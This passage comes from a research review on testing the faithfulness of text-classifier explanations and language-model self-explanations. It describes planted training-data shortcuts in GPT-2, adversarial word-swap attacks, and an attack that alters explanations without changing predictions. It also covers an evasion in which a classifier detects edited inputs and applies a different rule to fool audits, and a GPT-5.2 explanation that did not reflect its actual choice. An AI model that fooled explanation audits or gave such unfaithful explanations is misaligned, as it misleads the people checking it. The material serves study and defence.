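On text, the three methods were almost equally good. All of them explained at least 98.9% of the decisions, and their median explanations were the same size, one or two words. Removing words in random order took a median of two or three words for tweets and 8 to 11 for newsgroup posts to change the classification. Texts that flip after one or two removals are the easy cases, so the similar results are weak evidence about texts whose classification depends on many words together.

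The methods differed on behavioural data with nonlinear classifiers. For Facebook Likes, SEDC explained 70% of decisions, LIME-C 93% and SHAP-C 90%. SEDC got stuck when no single removal changed the score, as in the toy sentence, because it then had to pick an arbitrary feature to continue. LIME and SHAP remove many features at once while computing their weights, so they can detect such redundancy. But for data from the dating site Libimseti, SEDC's explanations were shorter, with a median of two features, compared with 4.2 for LIME-C and 5 for SHAP-C.

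SHAP-C also failed on some of the fraud data. It explained only 75% of the nonlinear classifier's decisions, because it gave every feature a weight of zero in cases with more than 12 active features. Increasing the number of samples from 5,000 to 7,000 raised the rate to as much as 100%, so the failures came from estimating the weights with too few samples.

Even exact SHAP weights can lead to an explanation that is too large. In the first of Fernández-Loría and colleagues' three systems, feature A₃ never affects the decision but has the largest weight, so SHAP-C would remove it first and keep it in the explanation.

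*FitCF* picks out the words with the largest attribution weights for a BERT classifier and prompts a language model to use them in writing a counterfactual. The prompt includes examples of earlier edits that flipped BERT's decision. The paper reports that attribution methods that were more faithful in the erasure tests led to better counterfactuals, as judged by flip rate, fluency and edit size. For news topics, ranking the methods by sufficiency gave the same order as ranking them by counterfactual quality (τ = 1).

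A match between the rankings could be due to chance, because the paper compared only four attribution methods, and two unrelated rankings of four items agree perfectly one time in 24. Comparing several measures on two datasets made a chance match more likely. The paper is also inconsistent about which methods are most faithful, naming LIME and SHAP in its analysis but LIME and integrated gradients in its conclusion.

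A high flip rate doesn't show that the weights identified what BERT responds to, because the weights explained BERT but the flip rate came from the language model's own labels for the original and edited texts. With Qwen2.5-72B as the editor, gradients gave the highest flip rate for news topics, 77% compared with 39% for SHAP, despite their poor results in the erasure tests. However, they required much heavier editing, with changes amounting to 99% of the original length compared with 34% for SHAP.

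### Planting the answer

To plant their shortcuts, Bastings and colleagues, who wrote *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added made-up tokens to some of the training texts and let these tokens determine the label. They used three rules:

- Single token: one token means "positive" and another means "negative".
- Token in context: these tokens determine the label only if a further special token is also present.
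- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

To check that the classifiers had learned the rules, the experimenters tested them on texts whose labels followed the planted tokens. The classifiers were right at least 99.7% of the time. Classifiers trained without the planted tokens were right 50% of the time, so nothing else in these texts could have revealed the labels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that this setup provides a controlled ground truth about what the model relies on, which human annotations can't provide.

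The main measure, precision, is the share of planted tokens that a method ranks at the top. For a two-token rule, a precision of 0.5 means the method typically found one token and missed the other. The table averages the published figures over the three rules and three datasets (short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments). An LSTM is an older type of neural network that reads a text word by word. The table uses the best settings for LIME and integrated gradients.

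| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Gradient × input | 0.44 | 0.82 |

The gradient method was the best for BERT but the worst for the LSTM. On Wikipedia comments with the token-in-context rule, both tokens were within the top 2 places of the gradient ranking on average for BERT, but only within the top 26 for the LSTM.

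Settings mattered as much as the choice of method. With the ordered-pair rule on short reviews, integrated gradients had a precision of 0.71 for BERT when the baseline was a mask token and 0.14 when it was padding. LIME usually did better when it replaced words with the unknown-word token than with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suspect this is because BERT doesn't see mask tokens while it learns the classification task.

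These tests did not include SHAP. They also show only whether a method finds a word that completely determines the label. Most words in real texts have smaller effects, and a method could find the planted token every time and still rank the other words badly.

Eshuijs and colleagues made the planted words more realistic by using actors' names, which GPT-2 relied on to a varying extent. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the classifier mislabelled every test review that named the wrong actor. At 0.1%, the effect was smaller but still clear. Even when 80% of the reviews naming an actor had the matching label, instead of all of them, accuracy on reviews with the wrong actor fell by 4%.

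They also found that a few attention heads, components that pass information between words, pushed the output towards a label as soon as a planted name appeared. When they gave the network a neutral name but copied in the activity that the planted name had produced through these heads, they reproduced 57% of the loss of accuracy on positive reviews. They used these heads to build an attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution, and report that it detects shortcuts effectively. They developed it on this kind of shortcut, so it may have an advantage there over general methods.

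When the classifier relies only partly on the name, the correct ranking of words in any one review is less certain. If the praise is strong enough, the classifier may label a review correctly despite the name, so an attribution method shouldn't necessarily rank the name first. Swapping the name and recording the change in log-odds would show how much the name mattered in that review.

### Why the rankings conflict

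Gradients came last on five of the six measures in *FitCF*'s erasure tests, but in another paper the gradient norm was nearly perfect at finding planted tokens when the classifier was BERT. Both papers tested BERT on the same dataset of short reviews, so the type of classifier is unlikely to explain the difference.

One possible reason is that methods differ in how they turn a word's gradient, which consists of many numbers, into a single weight. When Bastings and colleagues averaged these numbers instead of taking their norm, precision for BERT fell from 0.98 to about 0.42. Two papers can therefore use the name "gradient" for methods that perform very differently.

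A norm also has no sign, which matters more in some tests than in others. The toy classifier gives "A great flop" a 0.88 probability of being negative. A ranking by size alone puts "flop" first and "great" second. Erasing "flop" lowers the probability to 0.27, but erasing "great" as well raises it to 0.73, so comprehensiveness, the drop in probability after erasure, falls from 0.61 to 0.15. The missing sign isn't a problem for an editor that can rewrite both words, and it hardly matters in a planted-token test because the planted token outweighs everything else.

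The results for SHAP conflict too. It was among the best methods in *FitCF*'s erasure tests, but no better than chance when Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used editors to flip the fine-tuned Gemma model's predictions. The two tests used different models, SHAP settings and ways of changing the text, and the results don't show which difference caused the conflict. Running both tests on one classifier, with enough samples for stable SHAP weights, would narrow down the cause.

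LIME has the most consistent record. It led or nearly led the erasure tests, found short counterfactual explanations in Ramon and colleagues' data, and had a precision above 0.8 for both of Bastings and colleagues' networks. But Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh did not test it, and its lead in the erasure tests is the result that can most easily be criticized as circular. Bastings and colleagues recommend choosing a method for the shortcut one suspects by planting a similar shortcut in a copy of the training data, training the same type of classifier on that copy, and seeing which method finds the planted shortcut.

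## When does a substitution test mislead?

A substitution test misleads when people choose the edited text poorly or draw the wrong conclusion from the result. The result itself is rarely wrong, because the test records a real output of the classifier.

### Texts with gaps

Few training texts have words missing, so a sentence with masks or deletions is an out-of-distribution input. The usual objection is that the score may fall because the text is unfamiliar, not because it has lost information. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find this unconvincing for a single trained classifier, because removing the words clearly caused the change in score. Training on texts with such gaps might have led to a different response, but it would also have produced a different classifier.

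One objection to substitution tests is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the classifier learned from its data. Suppose someone trains BERT to label single words as positive or negative, then explains each decision by replacing the word with a mask token. Every explanation depends on the score for a lone mask token, which never appeared in the training data. That score depends largely on arbitrary factors, such as the random initialization.

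Hase and colleagues measured how much accuracy text classifiers lose under five methods of removing tokens. They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on SST-2 and SNLI with ten random seeds each, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. The methods were replacing the tokens with mask tokens, deleting them, setting their vectors to zero, blocking the network's attention to them, and averaging predictions over replacements from a language model.

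Mask tokens and blocked attention reduced accuracy the least. With BERT on SST-2, zero vectors reduced accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than mask tokens did. The language model's replacements were often more than 10 points worse than the best method.

That last result is weaker evidence against fluent replacements than it seems. According to the *Supplement* to the paper, the other four methods used the majority label over ten random sets of gaps per text, while the slower replacement method used only one set. Accuracy is also a doubtful measure of how strange the new texts are. If half the words of a favourable review are missing, a language model may fill the gaps with criticism, and a classifier that then predicts "negative" is marked wrong even though the label fits the new text.

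Masking words also makes deception possible. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack, published by Slack and colleagues in 2020, in which a classifier detects edited inputs and applies a different rule to them. Suppose the toy classifier followed its normal rule for ordinary texts, but gave any text containing a mask a log-odds of 1 if "film" was visible and −1 if it wasn't. In "A great, moving film", "film" would have a SHAP weight of 2 and every other word a weight of 0. These weights add up correctly, yet replacing "film" with "movie" doesn't change the log-odds. Ju and colleagues reply that such attacks fail when users can inspect the model, but users of a commercial service usually can't.

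### Training on texts with gaps

Hase and colleagues address this by training the classifier on texts with gaps. Each training text appears twice, once whole and once with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed at random, with the same label both times. This raised accuracy on texts with gaps by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between removal methods. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

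The training also changed the results of erasure tests. LIME's comprehensiveness fell on all six datasets, for example from 0.52 to 0.36 for yes-or-no questions about a passage. Hase and colleagues think high scores are easier to get from ordinary classifiers because some odd inputs push their confidence close to 0 or 1. Comprehensiveness may also have fallen because a classifier that has learned to work from a few scattered words relies less on any particular word.

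Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the idea by masking from 0% to 100% of the tokens in half of each training batch. They also added a statistical test that compares the network's internal activity on masked test texts with its activity on similarly masked validation texts. Across 16 datasets, attribution methods that mask words became consistently more faithful, as measured by erasure. The statistical test can detect a mismatch but can't prove its absence. Both remedies also require retraining the classifier, so they don't help explain one already in use.

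### What fluent replacements solve

Fluent replacements avoid gaps in the text without retraining the classifier, but how much they help depends on how many words are missing. Pham and colleagues found that deleting a single word barely lowers a classifier's accuracy, which leaves little for a fluent replacement to improve. But LIME removes about half the words on average. When Pham and colleagues had BERT fill LIME's gaps, the resulting weights did consistently better in tests that removed the top-ranked words and retrained the classifier, but they did not agree better with human annotations.

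The language model's predictions now affect the result, which is a new problem. If a word is predictable, like "stepping" in "a good stepping stone", averaging over BERT's suggestions gives it a weight near zero even if the classifier depends on it. A tester can avoid this by excluding the original word from the candidates, but must then rely on replacements to which BERT assigns very low probability.

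A language model used as a classifier may refuse to answer, and *From Plausible to Actionable* warns that unnatural or synthetic inputs, including counterfactuals, can cause this. Testers should count refusals separately from label flips. The model may also answer from knowledge it acquired in training, so masking part of the input may not change its answer.

### Edits that change the correct label

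Changing "A great film" to "A terrible film" also changes the correct label, so the toy classifier should flip its prediction. The flip shows that the classifier responds to these words, and is not evidence of a fault. To judge a flip, one has to know whether the edit should have changed the label.

| Edit to "A great film" | Correct label | Toy decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great movie | same | same | right |
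| A terrible film | changes | flips | right |
| A superb film | same | flips | wrong |
| No great film | changes | same | wrong |

The error in the last row is easy to miss because the output doesn't change. Ju and colleagues found a similar failure in a BERT model that answers multiple-choice questions about a passage. When they replaced the questions with empty text, the model kept its original answer 64% of the time. This suggests that the model often relied on the passage and the options alone.

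For edits that should leave the decision alone, researchers can state the requirement formally. If C(x) is the decision for text x, then

C(x′) = C(x) for every x′ made by replacing words in x with synonyms

*S-GBT* (2026) belongs to a line of research that tries to prove this for a given text instead of testing examples. A proof covers every combination of substitutions, so for a text with five replaceable words and ten synonyms for each, it covers 161,051 versions, including the original. But these methods usually choose as "synonyms" the nearest words in a numerical representation of the vocabulary, and people may not consider those words synonyms.

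Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, studied four methods that attack BERT classifiers by swapping words. They showed crowd workers 100 swaps from each method in context and asked whether each swap preserved the meaning. For TextFooler, which picks from the 50 nearest words, 24% of swaps had an average rating of at least "somewhat agree". The figures were 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE, which both take suggestions from BERT and so can choose words that fit the sentence but change its meaning.

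Most attacks change several words, and one bad swap is enough to change the text's meaning. If each swap has a 24% chance of preserving the meaning, three independent swaps all preserve it only 1.4% of the time. Hauser and colleagues used this reasoning to estimate that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks did not preserve meaning.

This doesn't make all those flips correct. Replacing "pasta" with "pizza" in a favourable restaurant review changes the meaning, but the review is still favourable. Hauser and colleagues asked about meaning, so their estimate doesn't show how many attacks changed the correct label. Testers can find that out by asking people to label the edited text. For testers who care about meaning, *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) recommends asking people whether the edit preserved it, instead of how similar the two texts are.

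For identity terms, Garg and colleagues suggest leaving out sentence pairs whose correct labels may differ, such as "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". Requiring equal scores for such pairs could harm the more vulnerable group. They acknowledge that there is no perfect rule for choosing pairs, because the right answer depends on the task and the culture.

### Flips near the threshold

Suppose the toy classifier subtracted 0.1 from the log-odds whenever a text contained "movie". In a text with log-odds of 0.05, changing "film" to "movie" would flip the decision, although the probability would fall only from 0.51 to 0.49. In a text with log-odds of 3, the same change would not affect the decision. The substitution lowers the log-odds by 0.1 in both cases, so the flip mostly shows how close the text was to the threshold. Reporting the scores before and after the edit lets readers see this.

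Ju and colleagues recommend excluding low-confidence predictions when testing attribution methods, because the model's reasoning is more random when its confidence is low. That rule would be too strict for explaining individual decisions, since the decisions people dispute are often borderline.

Adversarial edits can also flip the decisions of highly accurate classifiers. In Hauser and colleagues' tests, the TextFooler attack flipped 85% of decisions on news topics and 90% on Yelp reviews, although the classifiers were 95% and 97% accurate on unedited texts.

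Many of these flips depended on the exact words the attack chose. Hauser and colleagues made eight copies of each text, replaced 40% of the words in each copy (ignoring very common words such as "the") with randomly chosen words of similar meaning, and added up the classifier's outputs. For news topics, this reduced TextFooler's success rate from 85% to 10%, though accuracy on unedited texts also fell, from 95% to 88%. A flip that disappears when other similar words are used is poor evidence of why the classifier made its original decision, though it strongly suggests that the classifier is brittle around that text.

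### Choosing among many edits

An attack that tries 50 replacements for every word will sometimes flip a decision by chance. If each irrelevant replacement had an independent 1% chance of flipping the decision, 50 attempts on one word would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one flip, and 250 attempts across five words would have a 92% chance. Real attempts on the same text aren't independent, but a single flip still means little unless one knows how many edits were tried.

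Replacing any of the four words in "A great, moving film" with "flop" or "terrible" flips the toy classifier's decision, but readers can't tell this from a report that mentions only the change from "film" to "flop".

One remedy is to sample replacements from a stated source and report the share that flip the decision. If the true share is p, the standard error for n independent samples is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

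Harbecke and Alt drew 100 samples for each word. If 10% of a word's possible replacements flip the decision, an estimate of that share from 100 samples has a standard error of 3 percentage points. However, sampling can miss rare replacements that matter. In Kim and colleagues' film review, replacing a comma with "not" flipped the decision, but BERT gave "not" a probability of 0.002, so 100 samples would miss it 82% of the time.

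Choosing a fixed list of replacements before running the classifier prevents testers from picking favourable words afterwards. Using the same list at every position also makes the original words easier to compare, because "flop" is tried in place of "A" as well as "film". But few words fit everywhere, and "Flop great, moving film" is as unnatural as a sentence with a gap.

Repeating a substitution test accounts for randomness, as when a language model labels the same comment differently on two runs, but it doesn't correct a biased choice of replacement words.

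Researchers can bias comparisons between attribution methods in the same way. Ju and colleagues tested three methods on SST-2 and could make any of them rank first by changing how the test modified the text. As in Pham and colleagues' experiments, the method that most resembled the test ranked first.

### Explanations that change when the decision doesn't

Attribution methods have a fragility of their own. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, introduced TextExplanationFooler, an attack that looks for small edits that change the attribution weights while the predicted class stays the same. It works as follows:

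1. Mask each word in turn and measure how much the attribution weights change.
2. Starting with the word that had the largest effect, try up to 15 synonyms with the same part of speech.
3. Keep the synonym that changes the weights most without changing the predicted class.
4. Continue until the edits reach a set share of the words.

They tested the attack on five datasets and six kinds of neural network, with gradients, integrated gradients and attention as the attribution methods. The attack changed the weights considerably for all of them, and far more than randomly chosen synonyms did. In one film review, it replaced "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage". The predicted probability of "positive" stayed at 0.99, but the correlation between the old and new integrated-gradients weights was below 0.2. Edits designed for one network or attribution method also worked on others,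 though less well.

Few readers would miss "wattage" in that sentence, although Ivankay and colleagues call the edits imperceptible. In their news example, the attack replaced "Rumsfeld" with "Clinton", which changes who the story is about.

Ju and colleagues make the more basic objection that the weights may have changed because the classifier did use different words. In the toy classifier, changing "A great, moving film" to "A fine, moving film" leaves the log-odds at 1, but the SHAP weight of "moving" rises from 1 to 2, and the weight at the edited position falls from 1 to 0. Both sets of weights are exact, and they differ because the classifier recognises "great" but not "fine".

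Ju and colleagues showed that this also happens in neural networks. They built a classifier in two parts. One part selected about 20% of the words in a film-review sentence, and the other classified the sentence using only those words. They then searched for synonym swaps that changed the selection without changing the decision. When they swapped up to 10% of the words, they found a version that shared no selected words with the original for 31.8% of the sentences, even though they counted synonyms as the same word. When they swapped up to 20%, they found one for 50.5%. A network that selects words so strictly may be less stable than an ordinary one, but the experiment shows that an unchanged label is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning.

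*Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (Burger, Chen and Le, 2023) later examined LIME, which Ivankay and colleagues had not tested. It first measured how much LIME's explanations varied when the text stayed the same. When only the number of samples changed, the average similarity to the default explanation was 84% for descriptions of symptoms and 71.5% for long film reviews. A change in the explanation after an attack can be attributed to the edits only if it is larger than this variation.

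Their own attack did not change the most important words. In one description of symptoms, it changed "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently". The predicted disease stayed the same, but "joint", from "joint pain", dropped from third to eleventh place in LIME's ranking.

LIME's apparent instability also depends on the measure used to compare two rankings. In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) counted an attack as successful if the similarity between the explanations fell to a chosen threshold. The table shows success rates for symptom descriptions with a threshold of 50%. The Jaccard index is the number of words the two lists share, divided by the number of distinct words across both lists. Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top of the list, and the table uses the version that does so most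 strongly.

| Measure of similarity | Exact matches only | Synonyms count as partial matches |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 98% | 8% |
| Rank-biased overlap | 24% | 24% |

When "puked" replaces "vomit", the ordinary Jaccard index counts one word as lost and another as new, even if both have the same rank. Most of the apparent instability under this measure came from such cases. The correction for synonyms may be too large, because the word representations it uses can make even unrelated words look somewhat similar. But the 24% under rank-biased overlap didn't change, so synonyms don't explain all of the instability.

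Computing SHAP weights several times for both the original and edited texts can help distinguish the possible causes of a change in the weights. If the weights differ no more between the texts than between runs on the same text, sampling error is enough to explain the change. If the weights are computed exactly, there is no sampling error, so any change must come from the classifier's scores for the full text or its masked versions.

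### What a swap cannot show

Even a complete set of substitutions would show only how the classifier's output depends on its input. The toy classifier adds the points for "great" and "moving" and limits the total to 2. Another program could use this rule:

log-odds = −1 + 2 × (great + moving − great × moving) − 3 × bad

It adds 2 for each word of praise and subtracts 2 if both are present. The two programs give the same score for every text, so neither substitutions nor SHAP weights can tell them apart. To find out which calculation a program performs, someone has to examine its internal steps or intervene in them, as Eshuijs and colleagues did when they copied activity between runs of GPT-2.

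Researchers also intervene inside a network when there is no clear way to edit the text. For example, changing the race of the person a text describes might mean changing a name, a neighbourhood and a way of speaking, and it is hard to know when the edit is complete. In *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024) instead change the vector that represents the text. They split it into a part that carries the information a linear model could use to predict the attribute, and a remainder that doesn't. They keep the remainder and use it to estimate what the other part would be if the text had the new attribute.

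Running the classifier on the new vector shows how the attribute affects the decision, even if nobody could write the corresponding text. But the method changes only the information that a linear model can detect. It also starts from the finished vector, so it can't show how the network computed that vector from the words.

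## Can a language model name the edit that would change its own answer?

FIZLE and iFlip use language models to edit texts for a separate classifier. When the classifier is itself a language model, a user can ask it for an edit that would change its own answer. A test of such an edit has three steps:

1. The model classifies a text.
2. The model writes a small edit that should change its answer.
3. In a new session, the model classifies the edited text without seeing the first two steps.

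If the model's edit changes the label it gives the text, the edit is a valid counterfactual explanation of its first answer. To find such an edit, the model can draw on its ability to write text that suits a different label and its ability to predict how it will label that text. The prediction matters less as the edit gets larger.

Suppose the toy classifier could write edits for "A great, moving film". "A terrible, tedious flop" would flip its decision, but also that of nearly any other film-review classifier, so writing it takes no knowledge of this one. "A long, moving film" is a smaller edit and looks reasonable, but the log-odds stay at 1 because "moving" is enough for a positive decision. Avoiding that mistake requires information about the classifier's rule. A high flip rate is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge unless the edits are also small.

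### Why the second classification needs a new session

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets. They ran the last step both in a new session and with the earlier conversation visible. The table shows how often the edited text produced the intended answer in four of their cases.

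| Model and task | New session | Conversation visible |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small, maths problems | 0% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, maths problems | 13% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, predicting income | 67% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, film reviews | 92% | 54% |

The earlier conversation contains the intended answer, so a model can repeat it without solving the edited problem. In the last row, the conversation had the opposite effect. In both cases, the result doesn't show how the model responds to the edited text alone.

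In one of the maths problems, a box weighs 2 pounds, triples in weight, gains 2 pounds and then doubles to 16 pounds. Llama 3.1 70B solved it. The researchers then asked the model to edit the problem so that the answer would be 25, and it changed the starting weight to 3 pounds. The correct answer to the edited problem is 22, and the model answered 26 in a new session. A starting weight of 3.5 pounds would have given 25. Low flip rates on maths problems therefore partly reflect poor arithmetic.

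On short film reviews, the models' edits flipped their own decisions 42% to 99% of the time in a new session. But the successful edits averaged 42% to 80% of the text's length, depending on the model, so many of these flips may be due more to heavy rewriting than to self-knowledge.

### Model size and prompts

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, and judged whether one sentence follows from another in e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human explanations. Both families date from 2024 and are well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

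The researchers compared three prompts. In the direct prompt, they gave the model the text and its label and asked for a minimal edit. In the dialogue prompt, they made the same request in the conversation where the model had classified the text. The words-first prompt followed FIZLE's guided version, in which the model lists the words behind the label before editing them. The table shows percentage flip rates for six of the ten models.

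| Model | Reviews: direct | Reviews: dialogue | Reviews: words first | e-SNLI: direct | e-SNLI: dialogue | e-SNLI: words first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1B | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 22.4 | 26.1 | 10.8 |
| LLaMA 8B | 79.9 | 96.5 | 93.5 | 64.8 | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| LLaMA 70B | 82.4 | 96.0 | 89.4 | 87.2 | 90.9 | 87.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 16.6 | 9.0 | 11.6 | 52.8 | 46.0 | 55.4 |
| Qwen 14B | 80.9 | 85.9 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 91.7 | 83.8 |
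| Qwen 72B | 94.0 | 84.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.2 | 92.0 |

Across all models, tasks and prompts, the rank correlation between model size and flip rate was 0.87. On average, the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size, but the gains levelled off in larger models. With the direct prompt, LLaMA's flip rate on film reviews rose by 77 points over the three doublings from 1 to 8 billion parameters, then by less than 3 points over the next three or so, to 70 billion.

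Other results also suggest that size matters mainly among small models. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used FIZLE's guided prompt to test models from the same two families, all with at least 7 billion parameters. Qwen's flip rate on e-SNLI was 65% at 7 billion parameters and 61% at 72 billion. For news topics, it fell from 35% to 29%. LLaMA's rates hardly differed between 8 and 70 billion parameters. The study used three labels for e-SNLI and Kalyvas and colleagues used two, so the flip rates can't be compared across the two studies, but the lack of a rise with size is still informative. Quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory, lowered the flip rate by only 1.5% on average.

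Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that their smaller models tended to succeed more often than the larger ones. But in their results for the simplest prompt, the larger model had the higher flip rate in 12 of 18 comparisons within model families.

Listing the words first made the edits smaller and more like what people would do. In 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task, this prompt kept the edited text closest to the original. Also in 15 of 20, it had the highest share of changes inside passages that people had marked as evidence. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that these edits look better without being more faithful, and that the listed words may reflect the structure of the prompt more than the decision. The loss in flip rate was uneven, however. Words-first edits flipped fewer decisions than dialogue edits in 13 of the 20 combinations, but more than direct edits in 11. The loss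 was clearest in the Qwen models with at least 14 billion parameters, where this prompt flipped the fewest decisions on both tasks.

Small edits are easy to produce if they don't have to change the model's answer. With the words-first prompt, LLaMA 1B left reviews about 83% unchanged but flipped only 3.5% of its decisions. Agreement with human evidence is a similarly weak test, because it measures how plausible an explanation looks to people. Agreement rose with model size (a rank correlation of 0.78), but larger models may just be better at guessing which words people would mark.

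### Comparing edits with the smallest one that works

None of these studies could tell how much smaller a successful edit might have been, because nobody can try every edit to a review. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by using very simple texts. Each text described a person or a house by two to four features, such as age and education, and the model had to give a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the person earned more than $50,000. The researchers wrote out every combination of feature values, between 1,600 and 1,936 texts per dataset, and ran each of seven models on all of them. For every text, they therefore knew the nearest one with the opposite answer. If d is the distance between two texts, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

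excess distance = d(original, edit) − d(original, nearest text with the other answer)

When the prompt only asked for a change that would flip the answer, nearly all edits worked, but they were far too large. The edits by OpenAI's o3 flipped its answer every time on all three datasets, with average excess distances of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When it had to turn a house into one worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house the dataset allowed (10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors) in 46% of cases. Such an edit works almost wherever the model's threshold lies, so it reveals very little about the threshold.

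When the prompt asked for the smallest edit that would change the model's answer, most edits were too small to change it. The average flip rate on the income dataset fell from 97% to 36%. For o3, it fell to around 40%, although its successful edits had excess distances of only 0.01 to 0.02. Averaged over all models and datasets, the share of edits that matched the smallest possible one rose from 3% to 15%, but no model exceeded 32% on any dataset.

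Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures. Unstable answers explain little, because 91% of Llama 3.3's failed income edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. The distance measure wasn't too hard either, at least for o3, which picked the nearest of four houses in all 1,000 trials. A more likely cause is that the models don't predict their own answers when choosing an edit. In 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning, the model compared distances correctly but often treated the classifier as an outside system. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised its flip rate only from 21% to 23%. The researchers note that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate session.

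Kalyvas and colleagues also asked for minimal edits, yet their largest models usually succeeded. One reason may be that film reviews contain words such as "dull", and replacing such a word with praise changes the score a lot. An age or a floor area has no such word, so the model has to estimate the value at which its answer changes. This makes these descriptions a stricter test of self-knowledge, though a less realistic one for text classification.

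### Words the model names as important

It is simpler to ask a model which words mattered most. Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, examined whether a model identifies those words better after seeing a counterfactual it wrote itself. They tested LLaMA-3 70B and GPT-4o on 100 Amazon reviews, 100 short film reviews and 100 long film reviews.

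In the direct method, the model classified a text and listed its most important words in one reply. In the "parallel" method, the model first wrote a counterfactual and classified this new text. If the label had changed, the researchers showed the model both texts and it chose important words from the original. If not, they used the direct method. In a "sequential" version, they showed the model its first list along with the counterfactual and let it revise the list.

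The researchers scored the words by masking them, having the same model fill the gaps to reverse the sentiment, and running the classification again. The table shows the percentage of decisions that flipped.

| Words masked | LLaMA-3: direct | LLaMA-3: parallel | GPT-4o: direct | GPT-4o: parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, top 1 | 82 | 82 | 69 | 69 |
| Short film reviews, top 1 | 70 | 71 | 62 | 69 |
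| Short film reviews, top 2 | 82 | 90 | 77 | 82 |
| Long film reviews, top 3 | 65 | 70 | 44 | 46 |
| Long film reviews, top 5 | 72 | 75 | 68 | 70 |

The parallel method was better in 11 of the study's 16 comparisons and equal in the other five. The sequential method sometimes did worse than the direct one. The parallel method's gains were small. None exceeded 8 percentage points, and a flip rate of 80% measured on 100 texts has a standard error of 4 points. The 16 comparisons also reuse the same texts, so they aren't independent.

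As in other tests where an editor fills the gaps, the answer may flip because of the new words rather than the loss of the named ones. The study did not include randomly chosen words for comparison, which would have shown how often this happens.

### Tests on newer models

In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Some questions asked the model to write an edit that would change its answer. Others described an edit and asked whether it would change the answer. To find the correct response, they sampled several answers to both the original and edited prompts and compared the most common answer to each.

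If only 5% of the edits change a model's answer, the model can answer the second kind of question correctly 95% of the time by always replying "no". The researchers therefore subtracted from each model's score the score of a simple rule that always gives the most common response. By this measure, the models had limited skill at predicting whether an edit would change their answer, and some small and mid-sized models did better than several that were more capable overall.

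In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a school maths problem whose answer was 623. Both said that adding a short misleading statement to the problem would not change their answer. With the statement added, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini did so in all ten. In another example, the edit was an instruction to Claude Opus 4.7 to introduce variables named "for_", "while_" and "range_" into a short program. The model predicted it would still write the program without a loop, but all five samples contained one, compared with two of five before the edit.

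Free-text explanations can be informative even when a model is poor at predicting its own answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps other models predict its answer to a similar case. They used 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, such as patients who differed in one or two features. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

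gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of errors that an explanation removes, so raising accuracy from 80% to 86% is a gain of 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%. They increased with size among the Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among the commercial ones. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This small advantage suggests that the explanations contain some information that an outside observer lacks.

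Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, explaining that one should not take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, which shows that the stated principle did not determine the choice.

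### Training models to explain themselves

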